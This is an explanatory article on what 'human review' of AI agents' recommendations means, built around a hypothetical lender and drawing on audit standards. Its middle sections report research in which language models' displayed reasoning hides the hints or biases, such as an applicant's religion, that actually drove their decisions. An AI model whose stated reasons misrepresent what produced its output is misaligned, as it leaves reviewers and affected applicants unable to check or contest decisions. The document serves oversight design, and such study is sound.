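# Human review of AI agents' recommendations: defining its depth, scope and attribution

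## What "a human reviews it" leaves open

Human review of an AI agent's recommendations means that a person examines what the agent proposes before an organisation acts on it. Organisations that let agents prepare decisions about loans, benefits or staff often promise such review, usually in a single sentence of a policy. That sentence can be true whether the reviewer glances at a list or spends an hour on one case.

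An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, without instruction at each step. It can query a database, read the result and choose what to look up next, whereas a plain chatbot just returns text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface to the outside, a representation of its state and a set of permissions. The permissions matter most for review. They range from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions that someone approves, to changing things directly, and a very capable model may have few of them. Agent-assisted decisions fall near the more restricted end of this range. The agent gathers material, analyses it or recommends an outcome, and a person or organisation is accountable for the result.

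When an agent handles a loan application, it collects the form, bank statements and credit record, extracts figures and compares them with the lender's criteria. It then produces a recommendation, which is the outcome it proposes for that case together with any reasons it gives. It also leaves a trace, which is the record of the steps it took, the sources it used and the reasoning it displayed. Somebody then gives an approval, such as a signature or a click, which lets the recommendation take effect. After that, other software sends the letter or releases the money.

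Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a trace includes the agent's reasoning in ordinary language, the tools it selected, the inputs it passed to them, its plans and its exchanges with other modules. They describe this material as dense, long and produced faster than most people can read. They also cite research in which the displayed reasoning did not reflect what had driven the agent's actions. The trace is the agent's account of the case, so a reviewer who reads all of it still needs the underlying documents to check it.

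Nothing in this sequence forces anyone to review anything. The software releases the money once someone approves it, whether or not that person has read anything.

### One policy, four reviewers

A hypothetical lender uses an AI agent to handle 400 small-business loan applications a week. The agent recommends declining 100 and approving 300, and 60 of those approvals are for large loans. The lender's policy on human involvement is one sentence: "All recommendations are reviewed by a human."

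One of the 100 declines concerns a bakery. The reason the agent gives in its summary is that repayment is doubtful, because takings over the last six months were a third lower than in the same six months a year earlier. Four different people could review this case. The bakery and the times given for each reviewer are invented.

- The batch approver opens the list of 400, notices that the totals look like last week's, selects everything and clicks "approve". This takes her two minutes. She never sees the bakery's name.
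- The summary reader gives each recommendation about a minute, so the list fills most of a working day. A fall of a third strikes him as a sensible ground for declining, and he moves on. He would have stopped at a summary that made no sense.
- The account reader opens the bank statements behind each recommendation. At fifteen minutes apiece the list takes 100 hours, more than two full-time people can supply. She adds up the bakery's takings and confirms the fall. Had the agent misread a column, she would have caught it.
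- The reason tester asks whether the fall supports a decline. He notices that two of the six months show no takings at all, finds a builder's invoice for a refit, and works out that in the four months when the shop was open it took as much as the year before. The agent had the figure right and drew a weak conclusion from it. At an hour apiece this way of working needs 400 hours a week, or ten full-time staff.

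All four comply with the policy. The most laborious takes 12,000 times as much staff time as the quickest, but the policy gives the lender no reason to choose one over another.

People who see only the word "reviewed" will make their own assumptions about what the review involved. The lender's managers learn that reviewers changed none of the week's 400 recommendations and infer that the agent made no mistakes. But the batch approver would have changed none of them however many mistakes the agent had made.

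The bakery's owner reads in the lender's letter that a person reviewed the decision. She infers that somebody looked through her accounts and considered the refit, and she may decide not to complain because she thinks a complaint would only bring a second look at the same facts. Her inference is wrong for three of the four reviewers. A regulator who finds a name and a time beside every decision infers that a named employee judged each case and could explain it. The batch approver could not explain any of them, and the summary reader could only repeat the agent's reason.

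The four reviewers differ in review depth, which is what a reviewer must read, check and judge about an item before approving it. The policy doesn't specify this. It only partly specifies review scope, which is which items, and which parts or stages of the agent's work, people review. The word "all" covers only recommendations. If the agent also turns some applications away as incomplete before they join the 400, those never become recommendations, so the policy remains true even though nobody looks at them. Nor does the policy require anyone to review the agent's choice of which documents to fetch.

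The policy also has no rule on attribution, which means recording what the agent did, what each person did and who answers for the decision. A log entry with a name and a time shows only that someone pressed a button. If the bakery's owner disputes the decline a year later, the lender cannot tell from that entry which of the four reviewers was on duty, or whether anyone ever agreed with the stated reason.

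### The bare word in real documents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on them heavily in its own research. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" in AI research. This wording distinguishes review from approval but doesn't specify which decisions it covers, who would review them or what the reviewer would have to do.

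Anthropic has been more specific about other measures. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the company's share prospectus, filed on October 26, November 2 and November 10, 2026. In the November 10 version, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner describes the plan for that situation, which is to monitor ongoing work largely with AI, by recording critical development activity and having AI search the record for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

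At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, these include waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Waiting periods create time in which people could review something, but they don't specify which decisions count as "certain decisions" or what a reviewer has to do, so on this evidence the phrase is still undefined.

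Anthropic's terms for its customers go further. The copy published as ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* requires anyone who uses the company's products for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions directly affecting individuals or consumers to have "a qualified professional in that field" review the content or decision before it becomes final. This specifies who must review and when, but not how. If the hypothetical lender's batch approver is a qualified credit officer, her two-minute review meets the requirement as worded.

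The IT services company Cognizant has a similar rule. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that humans must sign off on any transaction an agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics, and that Cognizant builds this requirement into the agents. Software can enforce such a rule because it can detect a missing sign-off, but it is much harder for software to detect whether the person signing has read the file.

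Mitchell and colleagues find the same habit across the industry. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "audit", "review" and "double-check" an AI system's output, but in the researchers' judgment, users have virtually no means of doing so.

### Approval, monitoring and "human in the loop"

People often use several related terms in place of "review". Approval is the easiest to distinguish from review, because either can happen without the other. An auditor who examines last month's declines reviews them long after they took effect and approves nothing. The batch approver approves recommendations without reviewing them. This can happen without anyone intending it. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the makers of the coding tool Cursor, observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests for permission. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

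Monitoring means watching an agent's activity for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to track how well people oversee the actions of the company's agents. Engadget lists three measures: how much agent activity is monitored, how long it takes for that activity to be reviewed, and how often something in the agents' behaviour is flagged. These measures are useful, but an organisation whose reviewers only glance at things could score well on all three, since the time until a review doesn't measure what the reviewer does. At the constructed lender, monitoring might raise an alarm if declines jumped from 100 to 180 in a week, but it would miss the bakery, whose decline is one of the usual 100.

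"Human in the loop" is even looser. Mitchell and colleagues define it as an approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. By this definition, a person who labels old loan files to train the next version of the agent is in the loop, even though they haven't examined any current application. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions that have merged: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises; and machine learning, where the human's responses become training data.

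Practitioners have noticed the vagueness. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, told TechTarget that companies use the phrase the way they say "sign this form", and no one reads the form. In the same article, the analyst Fern Halper asks whether the human is actively reasoning or "simply reviewing outputs and then clicking approved". Halper uses "reviewing" to describe weak oversight, while most policies would use it to describe strong oversight.

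Some US states are adopting human-review obligations for public agencies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees the same risk there, that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgment. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### What review is for

How deep a review should go depends on what the organisation wants from it, and there are at least four things it might want.

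The lender may want to catch errors, in which case the reviewer needs something to compare the recommendation with. A misread figure shows up only against the bank statement, so the account reader's review is deep enough to catch it, but the summary reader's is not. Only the reason tester would catch a bad inference from a correct figure. But if the lender mainly wants to know how often its agent misreads statements, a careful check of a sample will serve it better than a hurried look at all 400.

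It may want someone to exercise discretion where the lending criteria give a poor answer, as they did for the bakery. Accurate arithmetic doesn't help with this. The reviewer must know enough of the file to form a view and have the authority to depart from the recommendation. Leiva similarly sorts decisions into routine ones that an agent can make by rule, exceptions that call for some human judgment, and regulatory, ethical or legal matters in which a person must make the final decision. Discretion is also most vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other available evidence contradicts it, because the reviewer has no fixed answer to check against and little to rely on except the agent's recommendation.

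Giving the affected person a hearing means letting her put her case to someone able to change the result, which a reviewer can't do just by reading the file. The reason tester found the refit only because a builder's invoice happened to be in the file. Without it, he could have read for his full hour and learned only that two months were blank, while a short telephone call to the owner would have explained them. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from those who delegate work to an agent and those who operate it, on the ground that affected people need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy. At the lender, this matters far more for the 100 declines than for the 300 approvals.

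Finally, review may serve to establish who is responsible for a decision. Leiva advises naming an actual person who answers for it and letting that person stop it without penalty. This requires a review roughly deep enough for the person to explain the decision in their own words and to have had a real chance of stopping it. A signature alone takes less effort, but it puts the batch approver's name on 400 decisions she knows nothing about. The lender can then blame her, but no one can tell the bakery's owner why she was refused. Spatola, drawing on work by Ruschemeier and Hondrich on public administration, describes the same arrangement in government offices, where an official can remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine's output.

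## What a reviewer does at each level of depth

An organisation needs terms for the different depths of review so that it can ask its reviewers for a specific one. The six levels below are a working set devised for this reference. No standard-setter has adopted them, and others could reasonably divide the levels differently.

| Level | What the reviewer opens | Question the reviewer answers |
|---|---|---|
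| 0. No look | Nothing about this item | None |
| 1. Glance | The item's line in a list, or the top of the agent's output | Does this seem normal? |
| 2. Reading for sense | The agent's whole output | Is it clear, and does it agree with itself? |
| 3. Checking facts | The output and the sources it cites | Do the stated facts match the sources? |
| 4. Judging reasons | The output, the sources and the criteria for the decision | Do the evidence and reasons support the recommendation? |
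| 5. Independent judgment, then comparison | The criteria and the whole file first, the recommendation afterwards | What would I decide, and where does the agent differ? |

Levels 1 to 4 build on one another. Level 5 also changes the order of work, because the reviewer reads the file before the recommendation. In the lender example, the batch approver was at level 0 for the bakery because she looked at the week's totals but not at any individual case. The summary reader worked at level 2, the account reader at level 3 and the reason tester at level 4.

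In ordinary speech "checking" covers most of this range. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, asked students at Boston University what, if anything, they did to check an AI system's answer. At the start of the semester 34 of 100 described tracing the AI's steps and 25 described solving the problem again. By the end the figures were 26 and 30 of 99. Some compared the answer with course materials or online sources, and mentions of only minimal or conditional checking rose from 5 to 12. These are self-reports that language models sorted into categories, so the small shifts mean little. But a teacher who told this class to "check the AI's answer" would have got a glance from some students and something near level 5 from others. (Solving the problem again falls short of level 5 if the student has already seen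 the answer.)

The right level also depends on the task. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses agents to find and summarise studies of human-AI collaboration, checked the agents' work differently at each stage. When an agent had screened papers by title and abstract, the researchers judged the same titles and abstracts against the criteria. When an agent had extracted figures, they extracted the figures themselves and compared the two records field by field, which is level 5 for a factual task (auditors call doing the work again "reperformance"). The samples were small, with 30 papers per step in the final round, and the paper describes the checks as a sanity check, not a reliability study.

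### One application with three faults

Suppose a bicycle workshop asks the hypothetical lender for a loan with repayments of $1,500 a month. The lender requires a business to earn at least 1.25 times its total loan repayments, to have traded for two years, and to have secure premises for at least the next year. The agent recommends declining the loan, and explains in its summary that the workshop's earnings barely cover the repayments and its trading history is too short.

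The file contains three planted faults.

- The agent misread a figure. The workshop already repays $1,200 a month on an older loan, and the agent took this as $2,100. With monthly earnings of $3,600, the agent's coverage ratio is 3,600 / (2,100 + 1,500) = 1.0. The true ratio is 3,600 / (1,200 + 1,500) = 1.33, which passes.
- The agent left out a document. The owner uploaded a letter in which her landlord gives her four months' notice to leave. The file is called "scan_0147" and the agent never opened it.
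- The agent drew a bad conclusion from a correct figure. The workshop has indeed been at its address for eight months, but it has traded for nine years and recently moved.

Under the lender's criteria the decline is correct, because of the letter. Both of the agent's reasons for it are wrong.

At level 0, the decline takes effect and all three faults go uncaught. A level 1 reviewer sees a line containing "decline", "coverage 1.0" and "8 months". She would question a blank summary or a request for $75 million, but declines with numbers like these appear every week, so she approves this one.

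The level 2 reviewer reads the whole summary and also finds nothing wrong. He could catch a contradiction, such as a coverage ratio that didn't follow from the figures beside it, but here the arithmetic is correct and only the number that went into it is false. He might have noticed a conflict with the eight months if the summary had mentioned nine years of trading, but it doesn't, and he has no other document open.

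At level 3 the reviewer opens the bank statement, finds $1,200 and works out the true ratio, so one of the agent's two reasons no longer holds. She then checks the eight months against the application form and ticks it off because it matches. She doesn't open the landlord's letter, because she is checking only the facts in the summary and none of them refers to it.

The level 4 reviewer also asks whether eight months at one address shows a short trading history. It doesn't, and the company's registration confirms the nine years, so neither of the agent's reasons is valid. If he stops here, he will wrongly approve the loan, while the reviewer who only glanced at the file reached the right result.

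If he is going through the agent's reasons one by one, he has finished and stops. If he is going through the lender's criteria, he reaches the one about premises, sees that the summary has no evidence on it, and looks for some. Two reviewers could differ on this and both honestly claim level 4, so a definition of that level should require the reviewer to start from the criteria.

The level 5 reviewer opens every document before she sees the recommendation. She reads the letter and decides to decline because of the premises. She then has to compare both her outcome and her reasons with the agent's. If she compares only the outcomes, she records that they agree, and the lender sends the owner a letter with two false reasons.

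She also has to get the file from the lender's own records. If the agent assembled the bundle she reads, the letter won't be in it, and her independent view will rest on the agent's selection. Even a level 5 review can miss some errors. She can't find a document that nobody uploaded, and she may misread a smudged scan just as the agent did. When she and the agent disagree, she may be the one who is wrong. *AutoAnalysis* also used a second agent, built on a different company's model, to audit the first. The two agreed on 83% of the full-text reviews and disagreed where the auditor had been unable to open the full paper.

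At any level of depth, comparing the lender's list of files with the files the trace shows the agent opening would have exposed the missing letter. A reviewer or a simple program can do this in a minute, though somebody still has to read whatever the agent skipped.

This section describes what a reviewer at each level could catch, but real reviewers often miss things that were in front of them.

### Why one number is not enough

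The scale ranks reviews in a single order, but the depth of a review can vary separately from the time it takes and the amount of work it covers. A reviewer who spends an hour rereading the agent's summary is still at level 2, while one who spends ten minutes with the right bank statement is at level 3. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses reports of large amounts of agent-written code passing human review, and objects that the amount doesn't show how deep the reviews were or whether they ever changed a verdict.

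A reviewer can also have plenty of evidence but little independence, or the reverse. Someone who reads every document in the file, but reads the recommendation first, will tend to look for whatever the agent told her to expect. Another reviewer might decide from the application form alone before looking at the recommendation, so that his judgment is independent but badly informed.

A reviewer's power to change the outcome is also separate from the depth of the review. A trainee might work at level 5 on every file but be allowed only to add a comment, while a credit director could reverse any decision without ever opening a file. If the lender reports only that "a level 5 review took place", the workshop's owner still doesn't know whether that review could have helped her.

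Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, also argues that no single scale can capture the distinctions that matter in AI-assisted writing, because a text may be easy to trace but badly evaluated. The proposal rates six things separately, including who controlled the process and whether anyone can reconstruct it. Xexéo acknowledges that each extra rating gives a tired person another decision to make, and that the result looks more rigorous than it is if people can't reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. Loan reviewers will probably fill in little more than this honestly: a level and a note of what they opened, whether they saw the recommendation first and whether they could overturn it.

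### Right outcome, wrong reasons

The workshop's case shows that a recommendation can be right even when the reasons for it are wrong. Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out in *From Formulation to Articulation* that a second proof of a theorem corroborates the theorem but does not check the first derivation. Similarly, the landlord's letter supports the decline but does not check the agent's arithmetic.

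Often this doesn't matter. If an agent only suggests the order in which staff should open the week's files, a good order is useful even if the agent's reason for it is poor. Nobody relies on the reason, and staff can change the order at any time.

A wrong reason matters once somebody acts on it. The lender tells the workshop's owner in its letter that her earnings are too low and her history too short. She may pay off part of the old loan, or wait more than a year to apply again, when she needs a new lease. If she appeals instead, she will disprove both reasons with a bank statement and a registration certificate. The lender must then either grant a loan that it should refuse or give a third reason that it left out of the letter.

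Faulty reasons also do damage when cases repeat. If the agent misread the repayment because one bank prints its statements in an unusual layout, it will misread the statements of that bank's other customers, some of whom will have secure premises and deserve a loan. A reviewer who accepts the workshop's decline because the outcome is right leaves that error uncorrected. If staff or a later version of the agent treat this file as a model, "eight months at one address" also becomes an accepted sign of inexperience, and the lender starts refusing firms because they moved.

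### Whether the displayed reasons produced the output

A level 4 reviewer judges the reasons the agent displays, which may not be what produced the recommendation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a survey of medical scoring schemes, stresses that a model's answer can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause it. A checklist applied to the text can't detect this. Researchers call displayed reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what drove the output, and they usually test it by changing the input and seeing what happens.

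Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions containing planted hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. In an earlier experiment of the same design, which Young cites, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning in that experiment was longer than faithful reasoning, so a reviewer can't treat length as a sign of honesty.

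What a reviewer learns also depends on which text they open. By Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A level 2 reviewer who reads the agent's summary is therefore reading the less revealing text. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

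A lender's agent gets most of its information through tools, not from a user's message, and this seems to make its reasoning less likely to show what influenced its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models a cue about someone's preferences, such as their political leaning. The same words arrived either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. When the answer followed the preference, the reasoning was less likely to record the decision to tailor the answer if the cue had come through a tool. This held for all 15 models, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the models had to infer the preference from raw material like emails than when they got a plain summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor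 their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The test questions concerned matters like politics and ethics, not credit, but a lending agent also receives raw documents through tools, such as bank statements and landlords' letters.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on lending. The researchers took 2,500 synthetic loan applications, created paired versions that differed in one attribute, and had seven models approve or reject them. They looked for attributes that shifted decisions but that the models' reasoning rarely cited. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. One of Google's Gemma 3 models favoured applications in a formal tone by 4.4 points.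 The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and concede that some of their edits may have changed more than one attribute.

Their example of a flipped pair is the most worrying part for a reviewer. The reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. A level 4 reviewer would probably pass either file, because each reason is plausible on its own. The fault shows only when someone compares the two, and one pair proves little. The lender has to run hundreds or thousands of pairs to detect a shift of 3.7 points.

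There is a more favourable side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observers were other language models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

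If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, justified letting a car drive on into four men on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario swapped places.

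Displayed reasons are therefore worth reading but can't be trusted by themselves. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they are a better guide to the kinds of failure that occur than to current rates. Newer models' reasoning may also be harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

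### What a reviewer can still test

Some checks don't depend on faithfulness. The bank statement shows $1,200 whatever went on inside the agent, and eight months at an address is weak evidence of inexperience whether or not it led the agent to decline. *Position* (Mo, 2026), a paper on science done by AI agents, uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and justification (the case for accepting it). Chemists accepted the structure of benzene on the evidence, although Kekulé claimed to have found it in a dream. On this view, people can accept an agent's conclusion if the case for it holds up, however the agent reached it.

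This works very well for proofs, because a valid proof rules out the opposite conclusion. It works less well for loans. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example, the debt ratio served equally well to justify an approval and a rejection. When a decision leaves room for discretion, a good justification for one applicant doesn't show that the next would have been treated the same way, so the lender still needs to know what influences its agent's recommendations.

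Changing the input can reveal part of this. Anyone able to rerun the agent can replace $2,100 with $1,200, correct the trading history, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the agent still recommends declining but gives another reason, the first two reasons were not needed for the result. Changing only one input would show little, because either reason might be enough alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of this type that alters the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning.

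Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried a simple version of this on small open models. When a model rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added a sentence with that fact and asked again. In one of three designs, this moved the choice more than an irrelevant sentence of the same length did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. In the other two, the difference was not statistically reliable. The irrelevant sentences also affected the choice. In one design, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the rejected option's profile than when it was added to another's. A reviewer who tries this at the lender should therefore also make a change that ought not to matter and check its effect. The reviewer should also repeat each run more than once, because the same model can give different answers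 and different explanations for an identical input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

In Rastogi's data, about 32% of the models' specific complaints were that a fact was missing when the profile contained it. This error is easier to catch, because a level 3 reviewer can find it by checking the file, without running an experiment.

### Three published scales and the meaning of "full review"

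Other people have defined levels of checking for AI-assisted work, with different purposes in mind. Xexéo's evaluation scale is for authors who disclose how they used AI in a text. Tian and Narayanan's is for mathematical proofs. Mo's three unnumbered tiers are for research that agents carry out.

| Scale | Level | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Xexéo | E0: no revision | The author accepts the text without review |
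| | E1: automated review only | Only tools, such as spellcheckers or AI evaluators, check the text |
| | E2: partial human review | A person reviews selected parts or aspects |
| | E3: full human review | A person reviews the entire segment |
| | E4: multi-stage or independent validation | Several people, a domain expert, independent checks of claims, or documented editorial stages |
| Tian and Narayanan | A-0: no analytical verification | Neither experts nor a proof assistant have completely checked the indispensable reasoning |
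| | A-1: author or collaborator verification | The authors or qualified collaborators check or reconstruct the whole chain of reasoning |
| | A-2: independent expert verification | A qualified expert from outside the making of the proof checks it |
| | A-3: formal verification | A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks a formalised version |
| Mo | Automated checks | Consistency, format and basic statistical tests |
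| | Sampling-based review | People inspect random samples and flagged items |
| | Full review | Comprehensive human evaluation, for high-stakes claims |

Xexéo's scale mainly measures coverage. "Full" in E3 means that a person went through the whole segment, even if they opened none of the sources. Tian and Narayanan don't use the phrase "full review", but their nearest equivalent, A-1, is much more demanding because someone qualified must have checked every step that the result depends on. If a proof depends on even one unchecked lemma, the whole proof stays at A-0. They also grade numerical work separately, because a flawless calculation doesn't fix a faulty argument for why the calculation is relevant. Mo uses tiers to allocate limited attention and assigns "full" to the claims that deserve the most, but doesn't specify what a "comprehensive" evaluation consists of.

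The summary reader who reads every word of the agent's output on the workshop has given that text a full human review by Xexéo's definition. By Tian and Narayanan's standard he would be at A-0, because he checked neither the repayment figure nor the inference from the address. Under Mo's tiers, the result would depend on whether the lender counts a small-business loan as high-stakes, and then on what the lender takes "comprehensive" to mean.

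They also differ on automated checking, which is near the bottom for Xexéo and Mo and at the very top for Tian and Narayanan. The difference is understandable, because a proof assistant checks every step of a formalised argument against fixed rules, which a spellchecker or a consistency test doesn't do. Even then, somebody has to confirm that the formalised claim is the one the paper makes. Similarly, a program could recompute the workshop's coverage ratio, but no such program could certify that eight months at an address is little evidence of experience. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for research made by agents, in which automated stages verify the claims over minutes, hours or days, and human reviewers then spend days or weeks on judgment alone. At the lender, this would leave people with level 4 and make them dependent on a machine for level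 3.

Tian and Narayanan also tried their scale on real papers, and found that authors often don't disclose enough for their papers to be placed on it. Of the 24 entries in their comparison, nine have no A-level. In several of those nine, the authors had accepted responsibility for the paper, but Tian and Narayanan do not count that as evidence that anyone checked the reasoning. One author wrote that he had independently verified every statement and proof in the final version, which was enough for A-1. Another said publicly that he did not fully understand his agents' proof, and Tian and Narayanan put it at A-0, even though rigorous certificates backed its numerical parts.

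None of the three scales has an equivalent of level 5. Xexéo's E4 includes independent checking of claims, and the expert at A-2 comes from outside the work, but a reviewer at either level can start by reading the text or proof, without first reaching their own view.

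## How auditors and appeal courts define review

Auditors and appeal judges both work under rules that tie the word "review" to particular tasks. These rules also cover deference, a part of depth that the six-level scale leaves out. Deference is the weight a reviewer gives to a conclusion that someone else has already reached.

### A review is less than an audit

Accountants can vouch for a company's financial statements in two main ways. In an audit, the accountant seeks "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, which is an error or omission that could reasonably influence users' economic decisions. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022), the version of the international standard issued by the UK regulator, the FRC, defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor then gives a positive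 opinion, for instance that the statements give a true and fair view.

In a review engagement, the accountant seeks only "limited assurance" and so accepts a greater risk of missing a material misstatement than in an audit. The rules are in *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012), issued by the IAASB, which writes global auditing standards. The work is mainly inquiry (asking managers and other knowledgeable people) and analysis of whether the figures make sense together. An accountant reviewing a bakery's accounts might ask why sales fell in spring and compare sales with flour purchases. She must also check that the statements agree with the underlying accounting records, but she wouldn't normally trace individual sales back to receipts.

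The reviewer's conclusion is correspondingly weak. She writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the accounts are materially misstated, and she must tell readers that she did substantially less work than an auditor would. If she suspects a material misstatement, she must investigate until she can dismiss or confirm the suspicion. If she can't obtain even limited assurance, she must qualify her conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. ISCA, the Singapore accountants' institute, warns that a review may not suit a complex business such as a bank, because inquiry and analysis alone may leave too much risk.

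Even this modest form of review takes more work than was done by the person who read the summary at the hypothetical lender. He asked no questions and did not check the agent's figures against anything outside the summary.

A written definition of review doesn't guarantee that everyone does the same work. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026) would replace a 2005 standard for auditors who review their own clients' interim accounts, such as half-yearly figures. Since then, some countries have revised their own versions or issued extra guidance, and the IAASB reports that auditors now differ in how much work they do and how they report it.

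### A senior auditor's review of a junior's work

Within an audit, "review" also means checking a colleague's work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1201*, the reviewer evaluates whether the colleague did and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions.

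Whether the work was done and whether its results support the conclusion are separate questions. Suppose a junior auditor has to establish whether a wholesaler's customers really owe it the $2 million in its accounts. She writes to 40 customers, 31 confirm their debts, and she concludes that the $2 million is genuine. A senior who asks only whether she did the work will find 40 letters in the file and pass it. If he asks whether the results support her conclusion, he will want to know who the other nine customers are, because they might include the two largest debtors.

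Under the PCAOB's standard, how closely the senior has to supervise depends on the nature of the company and of the assigned work, the risk of material misstatement, and the team member's knowledge, skill and ability. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)* (2021) lists similar factors. In its examples, work by someone who examined the same information system last year may need a less detailed review if the system hasn't changed, and a complex new transaction may need a more detailed one.

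The partner who leads the audit must review the documents on significant matters and judgments, the financial statements and the audit report, but she need not read everything. She must also record the date and extent of her review, and she remains responsible for work whose review she delegates. The firm can specify whether somebody reviews every working paper or only selected ones.

Some audits also go through an "engagement quality review", in which someone outside the team evaluates the team's significant judgments. The AICPA, the US accountants' institute, says this reviewer does not evaluate whether the whole engagement complied with professional standards. One audit can therefore involve several activities called review, and marking a file "reviewed" is informative only if the firm specifies which one took place.

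### The FRC's guidance on AI tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, extended this approach to AI in March 2026. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central technical teams that build AI tools and methods at audit firms. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had published such guidance, and the guidance was not a response to faults found in audits.

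The FRC uses "review" for work on a tool's final outputs and "oversight" for what people do while an agent is still working. In oversight, people examine intermediate outputs, authorise the agent to continue or to take a particular action, or choose what it does next. They do this at control points that the firm defines in advance, such as when a certain intermediate output is ready or after a set amount of time.

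The bicycle workshop's loan shows why the distinction is useful. The agent never opened the landlord's letter, and its final recommendation doesn't mention it. A person at a control point just after the agent gathered its documents could have noticed the letter was unopened and sent the agent back to read it before it recommended anything.

For review itself, the FRC wants people who are competent to spot the likely faults, which for some tools means specialists. They should evaluate whether the output is:

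- appropriate for its intended use
- complete
- accurate
- consistent with itself
- consistent with what they know about the audited company.

They should also know the tool's main weaknesses, be alert to automation bias and apply professional scepticism, the auditor's habit of questioning evidence. Completeness is the hardest item on this list to check because a reviewer can't judge it from the output alone.

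The FRC adds that a review "may involve forming an independent view" to compare with some or all of the output. For an AI-written summary, this may mean reading the source material. For an AI-generated list of risks in a company's accounts, it may mean the auditor identifying possible risks herself. The FRC doesn't specify that she should do this before seeing the tool's list, so its description falls short of level 5.

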